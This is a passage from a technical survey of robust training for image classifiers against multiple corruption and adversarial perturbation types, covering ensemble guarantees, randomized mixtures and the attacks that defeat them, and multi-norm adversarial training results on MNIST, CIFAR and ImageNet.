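If type i is an attack, the loss contains a maximum. Let S_i be the set of changes that the attacker may make, so that

L_i(x_t) = E[ max over δ in S_i of ℓ(p_t(z + δ), y) ]

Jensen's inequality holds at every altered input z + δ, so it survives when we take the maximum over δ for each example and then average over the data:

E[ max over δ of ℓ(p̄(z + δ), y) ]
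≤ E[ max over δ of (1/T) ( ℓ(p_1(z + δ), y) + ... + ℓ(p_T(z + δ), y) ) ]
≤ (1/T) [ L_i(x_1) + ... + L_i(x_T) ]

The second inequality holds because using one change against all the models cannot do more damage on average than using the most damaging change against each model.

The top line is the loss of the averaged predictions under attack. The middle line is the loss of a randomly drawn model when the attacker knows the models and their probabilities but not which one will be drawn. The bottom line is the loss of a randomly drawn model when the attacker knows which one was drawn and tailors the perturbation to it.

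The game bounds the bottom line because each L_i(x_t) already includes an attack on x_t alone. So the guarantee holds even if the attacker sees which x_t was drawn, provided that the type of attack does not depend on the draw. An attacker who also chooses the type after seeing the draw can do more harm, as in the running example.

### Majority votes

The error rate is not convex in the prediction, so a guarantee on the error rate does not carry over to the averaged classifier. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives an example with two points, (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), both with label 1. One classifier computes the score x₁ + x₂, the other x₁ − x₂, and each predicts 1 if its score is not negative. The scores are 1 and −3 at the first point and −3 and 1 at the second, so each classifier classifies one point correctly. The averaged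 score is −1 at both points, so the averaged classifier misclassifies both.

Averaging can do more damage when there are more models. Suppose there are two labels, and three models give the correct one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The average is 0.43, so the combined answer is wrong even though only one model is wrong. A majority vote ignores how confident each model is, so its error rate is at most twice the average error rate of the models.

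To prove it, take any altered input and let q be the fraction of the T models that label it wrongly. If q is below one half, the correct label has more than half the votes and wins. The vote can therefore fail only when q is at least one half, that is, when 2q is at least 1. Counting a failed vote as 1 and a correct one as 0, its error on this input is at most 2q. Averaging over the data gives

error of the vote on type i ≤ 2 × average error of the T models on type i

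and taking the largest value over all types bounds the vote's worst-type error by 2(αv + R). The same argument works under attack, because the inequality holds at every altered input and so for the most harmful one.

The running example shows that the factor can be as large as two if its losses are error rates and A and B never err on the same image. After 100 rounds, the ensemble holds 50 copies of each. Under blur, A is wrong on 10% of the images and B on 50%, so the vote is tied on 60% of them. If ties count as errors, the error is 60%, twice the 30% of a random draw. If a coin flip breaks each tie, the error is 30%, because the flip chooses between A and B.

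With an odd number of models, such ties can't occur, and the factor falls slightly to 2T/(T + 1), which is 1.5 for three models and 1.96 for 51. Votes often do much better than this bound. If 51 models each erred on 30% of the images, independently of each other, their vote would be wrong less than 0.2% of the time. But networks trained on the same photographs tend to fail on the same ones, so the guarantee can't rely on independent errors.

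### Averaging the parameters

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for averaged parameters, but only when the set of possible models is convex and every loss L_i is convex in the parameters. Unlike a network with hidden units, logistic regression meets these conditions, because its score is a weighted sum of the inputs and cross-entropy is convex in that score.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show what can go wrong. For an input number z, let its output be

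b₁ · max(0, a₁z) + b₂ · max(0, a₂z)

and let the sign of the output decide the label. With a = (1, −1) and b = (1, −1), the output is simply z. Swapping the two hidden units gives a = (−1, 1) and b = (−1, 1), and the output is still z. The two networks agree on every input, so averaging their predictions changes nothing. Averaging their parameters makes all four numbers zero, and the output is then 0 for every input.

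Two separate training runs won't necessarily put their hidden units in the same order, so their parameters may average just as badly. Networks that start from the same parameters and stay close together may average well, but that depends on the training. Later experiments on CIFAR-10 measured how well such networks average.

### What the attacker knows about the draw

Choosing a classifier at random helps against an attacker who doesn't know which one was chosen. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, illustrate this with points on a line. Half of the points are at 0 and are labeled −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter are at 1, all labeled +1. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2.

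Each classifier errs on a quarter of the data without an attack and on all of it under attack. Against the first classifier, for example, the attacker moves the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0, and the classifier is already wrong about the points at 1. If a fair coin chooses the classifier, the attacker can move a point at 0 to the left or to the right, but either move fools only one of the two classifiers. The attacker can still move the points labelled +1 to 0, where both classifiers answer −1. The error is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, and it returns to 1 if the attacker sees the result of the coin flip before moving the points.

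The example shows that mixing can improve on two given classifiers, but not that the best classifier is random, because one that always answers −1 has an error of only 1/2, with or without an attack. Averaging the two classifiers' scores, −z − 1/2 and z − 1/2, happens to produce this classifier.

Meunier and colleagues also prove a minimax theorem for bounded losses that satisfy a mild continuity condition. The lowest risk a mixture of classifiers can guarantee equals the highest risk an attacker can force by choosing random alterations before knowing the classifier. On CIFAR-10, their mixtures gained a little over one percentage point in accuracy under attack compared with a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training for a mixture of two networks, and about twelve times as long for a mixture of four.

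Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had reported a much larger gain. In their theory, the attacker incurs a small penalty for each input it alters, or for the size of the alterations. No fixed classifier is then the best reply to its own best attack, and for every fixed classifier there is a mixture with a lower worst-case risk. Their method trains one network adversarially, then trains a second in the ordinary way on training images altered to fool the first. It draws the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, this mixture classified 55% of the images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

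The mixture's gain came from testing it with a weak attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) rebuilt the mixture with small ResNet-20 networks. The adversarially trained network alone had an accuracy of 45.66% under attack. The mixture had 61.10% under the kind of attack that Pinot's group used but 40.71% under a stronger one, so adding the second network had made the classifier worse. The same reversal happened on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where the single network had an accuracy of 24.33% and the mixture had 35.92% under the weaker attack and 19.54% under the stronger one.

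A simple calculation would have been enough to see that the reported accuracy was too high. The attacker can fool the first ResNet-20 on 54.34% of the images, and the mixture used this network about nine times in ten. The second network has no robustness of its own, as Dbouk and Shanbhag later pointed out, so the attacker can fool it on any image. If the attacker targets the first network wherever it can and the second network on the remaining images, the expected error is at least 0.9 × 54.34% + 0.1 × 45.66% ≈ 53.5%. A correct test would therefore have found an accuracy of at most about 46.5%.

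The old attack fails because it follows the gradient of the average loss. Suppose a sideways shift of 0.8 fools one network, an upward shift of 0.8 fools the other, and the total shift can have a length of at most 1. The gradient of the average points diagonally, so the attack ends at a shift of about 0.71 in each direction, which fools neither network. A sideways shift of 1 would have fooled the first network, and so half of the draws. Running the old attack with ten random restarts didn't fix this. The attack was slightly weaker, and the measured accuracy rose to 62.95%.

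Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack instead takes the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it estimates the shortest step that would change the network's answer, adds it to the current alteration, and keeps the result if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They prove that, for binary linear classifiers that all label the clean input correctly, this procedure finds a harmful alteration whenever one exists. They have no such proof for neural networks, so its results for those are only upper limits on the true accuracy.

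Their 2023 paper determines exactly when a draw between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the classifiers' error rates under attack, and let P be the share of examples on which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single alteration that fools both. A mixture beats the better classifier if and only if P is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mixture is then a fair coin, with an error of

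(η₁ + η₂ − P) / 2

In the example with points on a line, η₁ = η₂ = 1 and P = 1/2, which gives 3/4 again. In practice P tends to be small, because an alteration that fools one network often fools another.

Some gain remains even under the stronger attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained networks one after another, each against attacks on the mixture so far, and recomputed the probability of drawing each network as they went. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five ResNet-20 networks reached 47.35% accuracy under attack, compared with 41.99% for a single network. A mixture of four larger ResNet-18 networks reached 52.13%. A rival method that averages the outputs of four networks reached 52.15%, but needed four times as much computation for each image. Drawing one network at random is therefore a good choice for a developer with little computing power at the time of use.

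The protection is weaker if an attacker can try repeatedly. An alteration that fools half of the draws has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The attacker can also submit the same input many times and average the answers to estimate the classifier's overall behaviour. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such averages in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) to defeat a defence that resized and padded images at random. Its designers had called an attack over so many random choices computationally impossible.

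The same approach still works against newer defences. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attacker who averaged repeated queries succeeded in almost 80% of attempts against one earlier randomised defence and 70% against two others. The paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the network's output scores, resisted the attack better.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a way to test how much of a defence's measured robustness comes from randomness. It splits that robustness into the part that remains when the attack and the test use the same random choices, and a residual that comes from the randomness, which it treats as difficulty in finding attacks and not as real robustness. For drawn models, the first part is the accuracy against an attacker who sees the draw. The residual can be real robustness for these models, since the improvement from 1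 to 3/4 in the example on the line holds against the best possible attack. But a weak attack can also inflate the residual, so a developer should report both parts.

Regulations may also restrict the use of random classifiers, according to *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), which gives conditions under which they do better than fixed ones when people alter their own data to get a favourable decision. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to remove the randomness from classifiers that add random noise to the input, by drawing several noise patterns in advance and combining the resulting predictions. The number of patterns needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. Averaging the predictions of the T models likewise gives a fixed answer in return for more computation.

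### Fifty small networks on corrupted digits

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, with 55,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units and about 814,000 parameters, and trained for 500 steps on batches of 100 digits. The game ran for T = 50 rounds, and they repeated each experiment ten times. They used four sets of corruptions, each with four types, counting the unaltered image as one.

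| Set | The other three types |
|---|---|
| Background | Light grey tint; gradient; checkerboard |
| Shrink | 25% narrower; 25% shorter; both |
| Pixel | Random change to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1: between −0.15 and −0.05; between −0.05 and 0.05; between 0.05 and 0.15 |
| Mixed | Checkerboard; 25% narrower and shorter; pixel change between −0.15 and −0.05 |

The training oracle had two versions. The hybrid oracle applies one corruption to each training image, drawn with probabilities equal to the current weights. The composite oracle feeds all four versions of every image through the same network and minimises the weighted sum of the four losses. Both are meant to minimise the same weighted loss, but the composite oracle does not choose corruptions at random and processes four times as many images per step. A hybrid network trains on 50,000 images in its 500 steps, less than one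 pass through the training set.

The first baseline trained all 50 networks on a single corruption type. The second, the even split, switched to the next type with each new network. The third used the hybrid oracle with all four weights fixed at 1/4, so it differed from the full method only in lacking the multiplicative updates. The table gives the cross-entropy on the worst type, averaged over the ten repetitions. All rows except the last are for a network drawn at random from the 50.

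| Method | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single corruption type | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Even split | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Uniform weights | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Game with hybrid oracle | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Game with composite oracle | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Composite oracle, averaged predictions | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

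A classifier that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The specialists do far worse than this on three of the four sets, because they assign high probability to the wrong digits on corruptions they weren't trained on. The even split gives every type the same share of the training over the 50 rounds, but it still produces only specialists. Pokutta and Xu's counterexample predicts this failure for a learner that trains on one scenario at a time.

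Comparing the hybrid oracle with uniform weights isolates the effect of the multiplicative updates. They lowered the loss by 33% on the background set, 15% on the shrink set, 7% on the mixed set and less than 1% on the pixel set. The pixel set may have gained so little because its four types are about equally hard, which would make uniform weights close to the best ones. The further gain from the composite oracle is harder to interpret, because Chen and colleagues did not run that oracle with uniform weights and it had four times as many images to learn from.

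Averaging the predictions produced by far the largest improvement, cutting the loss on the background set from 1.31 to 0.34. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged prediction cannot exceed the average of the networks' losses, and a few confident mistakes can explain so large a fall. If nine networks give the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and a tenth gives it 0.00001, the average of their losses is 1.16, but the loss of their averaged prediction is only 0.12. Networks with uniform weights would presumably have gained from averaging too. Chen and colleagues report the loss of the averaged prediction only for the composite oracle, so the figure of 0.34 supports averaging but doesn't show that the game helped.

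The theorem predicts none of these numbers, because every loss in the table for a randomly drawn network is above the theorem's limit of 1. The corruptions are fixed procedures that don't depend on the network, and the test used the same four types as the game, so the results don't measure robustness to attackers or to unfamiliar corruptions.

Every method in the table used 50 networks, each trained for 500 steps. The experiment did not include a natural comparison, a single network trained on uniform weights for all 25,000 steps, which would need only one evaluation per image. The networks were small enough that training 50 of them took little compute, which would not be true of large networks.

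Chen and colleagues also tracked how the weights changed from round to round. The changes shrank quickly, and the weights settled on the same distribution in independent runs. Once they had settled, further rounds brought little improvement.

In the running example with A, B and C, by contrast, the weights never settled. Under the update rule, the ratio between two types' weights stays constant only if the new network has equal losses on both. Settled weights therefore suggest that each new network was itself a compromise, with nearly equal losses on all the types that still had much weight.

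The step size in these experiments was √(ln m / (2T)), or about 0.12 for m = 4 types and T = 50 rounds. A rerun with a step size of about 0.56 lowered the worst-type loss with both oracles, because the weights reached the stable distribution sooner. This agrees with the regret analysis, which gives a best step size of 0.47 for the same m and T when losses lie between 0 and 1. Chen's group tried only these two step sizes.

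## 2019: Training against several adversarial attacks at once

Measuring the loss on one of Chen and colleagues' corruptions took a single pass over the images. An attack requires a separate search for the most harmful change to each image, and training against several attacks produces several altered copies of every image. Starting in 2019, three groups proposed ways to train on these copies. All three worked with attacks that limit the size of the change but use different measures of size.

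### Three measures of size

Let δ be the list of changes to an image's pixels, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An attack bounded in one of these norms may use any δ whose norm is at most a radius ε.

For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, common perturbation radii are 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. The ℓ∞ attacker can shift every pixel by 0.3, a change with an ℓ1 norm of 235. The ℓ1 attacker can turn ten black pixels white, which changes each by 1. The ℓ2 attacker can turn four black pixels white or shift every pixel by about 0.07. None of the three sets of allowed perturbations contains another, so a model that resists one attack may not resist the others.

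The usual way to search such a set is projected gradient ascent, the inner maximisation of Mądry and colleagues. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small step v raises the loss by about v · g, and the best step of size s depends on the norm:

- ℓ∞: change every pixel by s, in the direction of the sign of its gradient
- ℓ2: move a distance s along g itself
- ℓ1: spend all of s on the one pixel with the largest gradient

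If a step leaves the allowed set, the attack moves back to the nearest point in it. For ℓ∞, it limits each pixel's change to at most ε. For ℓ2, it scales the whole change down to length ε. For ℓ1, it shrinks every pixel's change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until their sizes add up to ε.

An ℓ1 attack that changes one pixel at a time is too slow for training, so Tramèr and Boneh spread each step over the pixels with the largest gradients, skipping those that are already fully black or white and cannot move further. When they fixed the share of pixels changed in each step during training on CIFAR-10, the network overfitted and did not become generally robust, so they drew it at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack.

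### A proof that robustness can trade off

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for some data, no classifier can resist two of these attacks at once. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is a constant divided by √d. Each weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label on its own, but their sum can predict it well.

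With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p₀ = 0.95, the sum of the weak features has mean 300y and standard deviation 100, so its sign almost always matches y. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 2η = 0.06 can reverse the mean of every weak feature, but it hardly affects x₀. An ℓ1 attack of radius 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1 but can't change the sum much.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under ℓ∞ | Error under ℓ1 |
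|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

By the theorem, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 over the two attacks when the radii are 2η for ℓ∞ and 2 for ℓ1. The proof uses only one fixed change for each attack. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature, and the ℓ1 attacker replaces x₀ by −x₀.

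After the ℓ∞ change, an input with label +1 has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. After the ℓ1 change, an input with label −1 looks exactly the same. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on inputs of this kind, and let q be the probability that it answers +1 on the opposite kind, where the strong feature is typical of −1 and the weak ones of +1. Then

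accuracy under the ℓ∞ change = p/2 + (1 − q)/2
accuracy under the ℓ1 change = q/2 + (1 − p)/2

The two accuracies sum to 1 for every p and q, so the two errors also sum to 1. An attacker who searches for the most harmful change causes at least as much error as these fixed changes do, which proves the theorem.

With a weight of 1/2 on each attack, every classifier has a weighted loss of at least 1/2, so no mixture of classifiers has a worst-type loss below 1/2. The classifier that always answers +1 has a worst-type loss of 1/2, so the value of the game is exactly 1/2. Choosing between the two specialists with a fair coin gives an error of 52.4% under ℓ∞, slightly worse than a constant answer. Keeping the draw secret does not help, because the two changes in the proof do not depend on the classifier.

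The guarantee for the averaged ensemble still holds on such data, but it promises nothing better than guessing.

A similar conflict exists between ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid and let the spatial attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. A classifier can ignore those positions or rely on the strong feature, and each choice makes it vulnerable to one of the attacks. In a slightly altered model, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

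It is uncertain how far these results apply to photographs. The radii in the theorem are just large enough to reverse each group of features, and the paper describes other settings of the same model in which a classifier can resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh say that their data are much simpler than real images and do not necessarily show that the conflict is unavoidable for real images.

### Training on all the attacks or on the worst one

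For real images, Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training schemes. Both run every attack on every training image, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The average scheme trains on all the altered copies equally, so its objective is the average loss over types, with the weights fixed at 1/m. The maximum scheme trains only on the copy with the highest loss, so its objective is the worst-per-example loss. Neither scheme uses the worst-type loss as its objective.

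The table gives their accuracies, in per cent, on 1,000 MNIST test digits. The last column gives the union accuracy, which is the percentage of digits that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

| Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| Average scheme | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
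| Maximum scheme | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Without a trade-off, one network could match each specialist on the attack that specialist was trained on and reach a union accuracy of up to 71.8%. The two schemes reach about 50%, which is still far higher than any specialist's.

Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking, in which the gradient stops pointing towards harmful changes. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST learn filters that ignore any pixel value below about 0.3. Most pixels in a digit are black, and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.3 cannot raise them above that value. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can, but the gradient at a black pixel is nearly zero, so gradient ascent does not find which pixels to change.

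Attacks that use only the network's predictions find adversarial examples that gradient ascent misses. For the network trained on ℓ∞ alone, accuracy under ℓ2 was 78.1% with gradient ascent and 14.0% with a gradient-free attack. For the maximum scheme, it was 75.7% and 59.7%. Because of this masking, a weighting player that measured losses by gradient ascent would underestimate the loss from ℓ2 attacks and give them less weight when the network needed more training on them.

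On CIFAR-10, with radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1, the specialists had accuracies of 71.0% and 66.2% on the attacks they were trained on. The maximum scheme reached a union accuracy of 61.1% and the average scheme 59.4%. Both networks had 100% accuracy on the training data, so the trade-off appeared only on new images, and a weighting player that used only training errors would have had no errors to base its weights on.

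Another CIFAR-10 experiment, with ℓ∞ attacks and rotations, shows that training can fail to find a better classifier. Rotating a photograph leaves black pixels at its edges. A classifier that checked for these pixels could send rotated pictures to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist, for an average accuracy of about 77%. The average scheme, which targets this quantity, reached 73.0%.

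Attackers can also combine types. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who splits the budget between two types on the same image. They prove that this gains nothing against linear classifiers when both types are norm-bounded. On CIFAR-10 it gained little, lowering the maximum scheme's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining ℓ∞ noise with rotation lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. No weighting of the two separate types covers this case, because no training image undergoes both, so a developer who expects combinations has to add them to the family.

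### The worst norm at every step

The maximum scheme runs three separate searches, each confined to its own set, and compares only their end points. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, let a single search switch between norms. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), repeats three operations from the current change δ:

1. Compute the gradient once, and take the best step for each norm.
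2. Project each of the three results onto the set for its own norm.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss as the new δ.

The last step ends with a projection, so the final change always lies in one of the three sets. Like the maximum scheme, this method targets the worst loss for each example, but its search can begin with small changes to every pixel and finish with large changes to a few if that raises the loss faster.

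With the usual MNIST radii, the method reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, and its accuracies under the separate attacks ranged only from 62.7% to 67.9%. When Maini and colleagues retrained the two older schemes and tested them with a wider set of attacks, the maximum scheme reached 42.1% and the average scheme 34.9%. Tramèr and Boneh had reported much higher figures at the same radii, so union accuracies from different papers are hard to compare even when the radii match.

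On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, stepwise training reached a union accuracy of 47.0%. The average scheme reached 40.6% and the maximum scheme only 34.9%, even though the maximum scheme targets union accuracy. Maini and colleagues attribute its low score to training that settles in poor local minima. The maximum scheme was also hard to tune on MNIST, where only about 10% of the settings they tried gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the settings for stepwise training gave more than 50%.

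### Weights with a pull towards equality

Wang and colleagues looked for stability in the weights instead. Let F_i be the loss on one image under attack i. To stop all the weight from jumping to one attack, they subtract a penalty for unequal weights from the weighted loss:

max over w of [ w_1 F_1 + ... + w_m F_m − (γ/2) ( (w_1 − 1/m)² + ... + (w_m − 1/m)² ) ]

The constant γ sets the strength of the pull towards equal weights. With two attacks, setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on the first:

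w_1 = 1/2 + (F_1 − F_2) / (2γ), cut off at 0 and 1

Suppose two attacks have losses of 0.5 and 0.1. With γ = 10 the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, and with γ = 1 they are 0.7 and 0.3. At γ = 0.4 and below, all the weight is on the first attack. The objective approaches that of the average scheme as γ grows without limit, and that of the maximum scheme as γ goes to zero. With any number of attacks, all the weight is on the worst one when γ is no larger than the gap between the two highest losses.

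The penalty is largest when all the weight is on one attack, where it equals (γ/2)(1 − 1/m). The new objective is therefore below the true maximum by at most this amount. With three attacks and γ = 0.1, the difference is at most about 0.033.

Multiplicative weights also favours equal weights, but this preference weakens during training. After any number of rounds, its weights maximise the weighted total loss minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. The totals grow with every round while the penalty keeps the same scale, so the penalty has less and less effect. The quadratic penalty is weighed against only the current losses, so its effect doesn't fade in this way. With a fixed γ, the scheme that uses the quadratic penalty therefore keeps targeting a compromise between the average loss and the worst-per-example loss, however long training lasts.

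The weights, like the attacks, are updated by projected gradient ascent. Each step adds β [F_i − γ(w_i − 1/m)] to weight i, where β is the step size. The projection then subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to zero, so that the weights sum to one again. For example, with two equal starting weights, losses fixed at 0.5 and 0.1, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.65, and approaches 0.7. Training alternates between one ordinary update of the network and several joint updates of the attacks and the weights.

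The convergence theorem covers a different problem, in which an attacker looks for one change δ that fools several fixed networks. Here the weights w are on the networks, and the attacker lowers a loss that is small when the attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues show that alternating single steps on δ and w approach a stationary point, where small moves no longer help, at a rate of 1/T over T iterations. The losses must have gradients that change smoothly with δ, the allowed changes must form a closed, bounded, convex set, and both step sizes must be small enough.

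The proof relies on the pull to make the objective strongly concave in w, which means that the objective curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. In robust training, the inner maximisation is also over the attacks on the network, and the loss is not concave in those. Wang and colleagues call convergence for that general problem an open question, apart from a result that needs an additional condition on the objective. Even a proof of convergence to a stationary point would be weaker than the bound that holds for the averaged ensemble when the training oracle is good.

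In the first experiments, adjusting the weights on the attacks during training worked only slightly better than weighting them equally. On MNIST, with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.2 and ℓ2 attacks of radius 2, it raised a simple multilayer network's accuracy under the stronger attack on each image from 72.23% to 73.43%. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, accuracy rose from 84.29% to 84.82%. Adding a term that pushes the gradients for the two attacks apart raised all four accuracies but shrank the gaps to 0.15 and 0.03 points. With only two attacks of similar difficulty, equal weights may already be close to the best ones. When the two attacks differed greatly in strength, neither scheme was always the best.

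Wang, Zhang and colleagues published the revised paper in 2021 under a new title, *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*. It treats training as an extension of their work on attacks, but adds a comparison on three norms at the radii Maini's group used. The table gives the union accuracies in per cent.

| Scheme | Loss it targets | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average over types | 34.9 | 40.6 |
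| Maximum | Worst-per-example loss | 42.1 | 34.9 |
| Worst norm at each step | Worst-per-example loss | 58.4 | 47.0 |
| Weights with a quadratic pull | Between the average and the worst-per-example loss | 64.1 | 48.7 |

Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks, the weighted scheme still outperformed stepwise training, scoring 59.3% against 55.9% on MNIST and 46.2% against 44.1% on CIFAR-10. Training with it took 1.15 times as long as with the average or maximum scheme. Its lead over averaging is much larger here than in the first experiments, but the figures for the three older schemes are taken from results published by Maini's group, so some of the gap may come from other differences in training.

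### Results in 2025 and 2026

These schemes are now mostly used as baselines, but testing against several norms is still far from universal. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The models' accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower when judged on their worst norm instead of ℓ∞ alone, and models trained against ℓ∞ were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

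For small networks on CIFAR-10, the highest recent figures come from *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty on correlations between a network's parameters. It builds on a 2024 method by Jiang and Singh that aligns a network's outputs under attacks in different norms. The table gives union accuracy (%) under AutoAttack for a PreAct ResNet-18.

| Method | ℓ∞ 2/255, ℓ2 0.5, ℓ1 12 | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1.5, ℓ1 12 |
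|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2019 | 56.4 | 35.6 |
| Croce and Hein, 2022 | 55.4 | 25.5 |
| Jiang and Singh, 2024 | 59.1 | 37.1 |
| *S2O* | 59.9 | 37.5 |

Seven years of work have improved on the 2019 scheme by only 3.5 and 1.9 points on this network, but 59.9% is not necessarily the limit. Against ℓ∞ attacks alone, the same paper reports about 48% for the small network and 61.4% for a wider one trained with a million generated images, so larger networks and more data would probably raise the union accuracy too.

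On harder data, the leading approach returns to combining specialists. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) train one network against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, and connect them by a curve through parameter space. They train the curve's shape with the stepwise method, so that the networks along it resist attacks in all three norms to some degree. Four points on the curve serve as specialists, one for clean images and one for each norm, and small routers inside the finished network choose between them for each input. The specialists share all but a few layers, which saves memory.

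On CIFAR-100, this network reached a union accuracy of 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for stepwise training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 39.65%, compared with 35.84%. Using specialists in five layers instead of three raised the network's union accuracy to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on the ImageNet subset.

Attackers can also target the routers. Zhang and Wang tested an ℓ∞ attack that steers inputs to the ℓ1 specialist and fools that specialist at the same time. When they admitted specialists with low accuracy under their worst norm, accuracy under this attack on the ImageNet subset was only 15.67%, even though accuracies under ordinary attacks had risen. With stricter selection it was 38.18%, and on CIFAR-100 it was 14.58%. The last two figures are below the reported union accuracies, which are therefore probably somewhat too high, and the lead over stepwise training on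 CIFAR-100 may not be real. A random draw from the averaged ensemble avoids this weakness because the input does not affect which model is drawn.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "union". *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Accuracies of 40% and 60% would give a union accuracy of 50% by that definition, but the share of images classified correctly under both attacks cannot exceed 40%.

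In the recent results that use the strict definition, the union accuracy is close to the accuracy under the worst single norm. For *S2O*, both are 59.9% at the first set of radii, and they are 37.5% and 37.6% at the second. Zhang and Wang report 18.23% and 19.71% on CIFAR-100. As in Awasthi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the attacks mostly succeed on the same images, so for such networks a bound on the worst-type loss would nearly bound the worst-per-example loss too. However, these networks were all trained on the worst attack for each image, and a network trained with a single set of attack weights for the whole data set might fail on different images under different norms.

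## 2021: Multiplicative weights over attack types

Tramèr and Boneh's two schemes run every attack on every training image, so each new attack adds computation, and neither scheme has a bound on the worst-type loss. Awasthi and colleagues at Google Research addressed both problems by returning to the game. In work presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021, they used multiplicative weights to set how often each of six attacks appears in training. Their theorem applies to an ensemble of many networks, but in their experiments they trained a single network and took several shortcuts that the proof does not allow.

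### Attacks on pixels and on waves

Three of the six attacks change an image's pixels and limit the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of the change. The other three apply the same limits to the image's discrete cosine transform (DCT), a sum of wave patterns. For a square image with d rows and d columns, let z(r, s) be the brightness of the pixel in row r and column s, counting from 0. The coefficient V(a, b) measures how strongly wave pattern (a, b) is present:

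V(a, b) = N_a N_b × sum over all r, s of z(r, s) · cos(π(r + 1/2)a/d) · cos(π(s + 1/2)b/d)

N_a is √(1/d) when a = 0 and √(2/d) otherwise, and N_b is defined the same way. *LEA2* (2023), which studies robustness at different image frequencies, explains that these factors keep the ℓ2 norm of the image unchanged. Small values of a and b correspond to slow changes in brightness across the image, and large values to fine texture. An inverse transform recovers the pixels exactly.

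To attack the coefficients, Awasthi and colleagues put two fixed layers in front of the network, one for the DCT and one for its inverse. The layers cancel out on an ordinary image. The attacker adds a perturbation between them, follows the gradient as usual, and then clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

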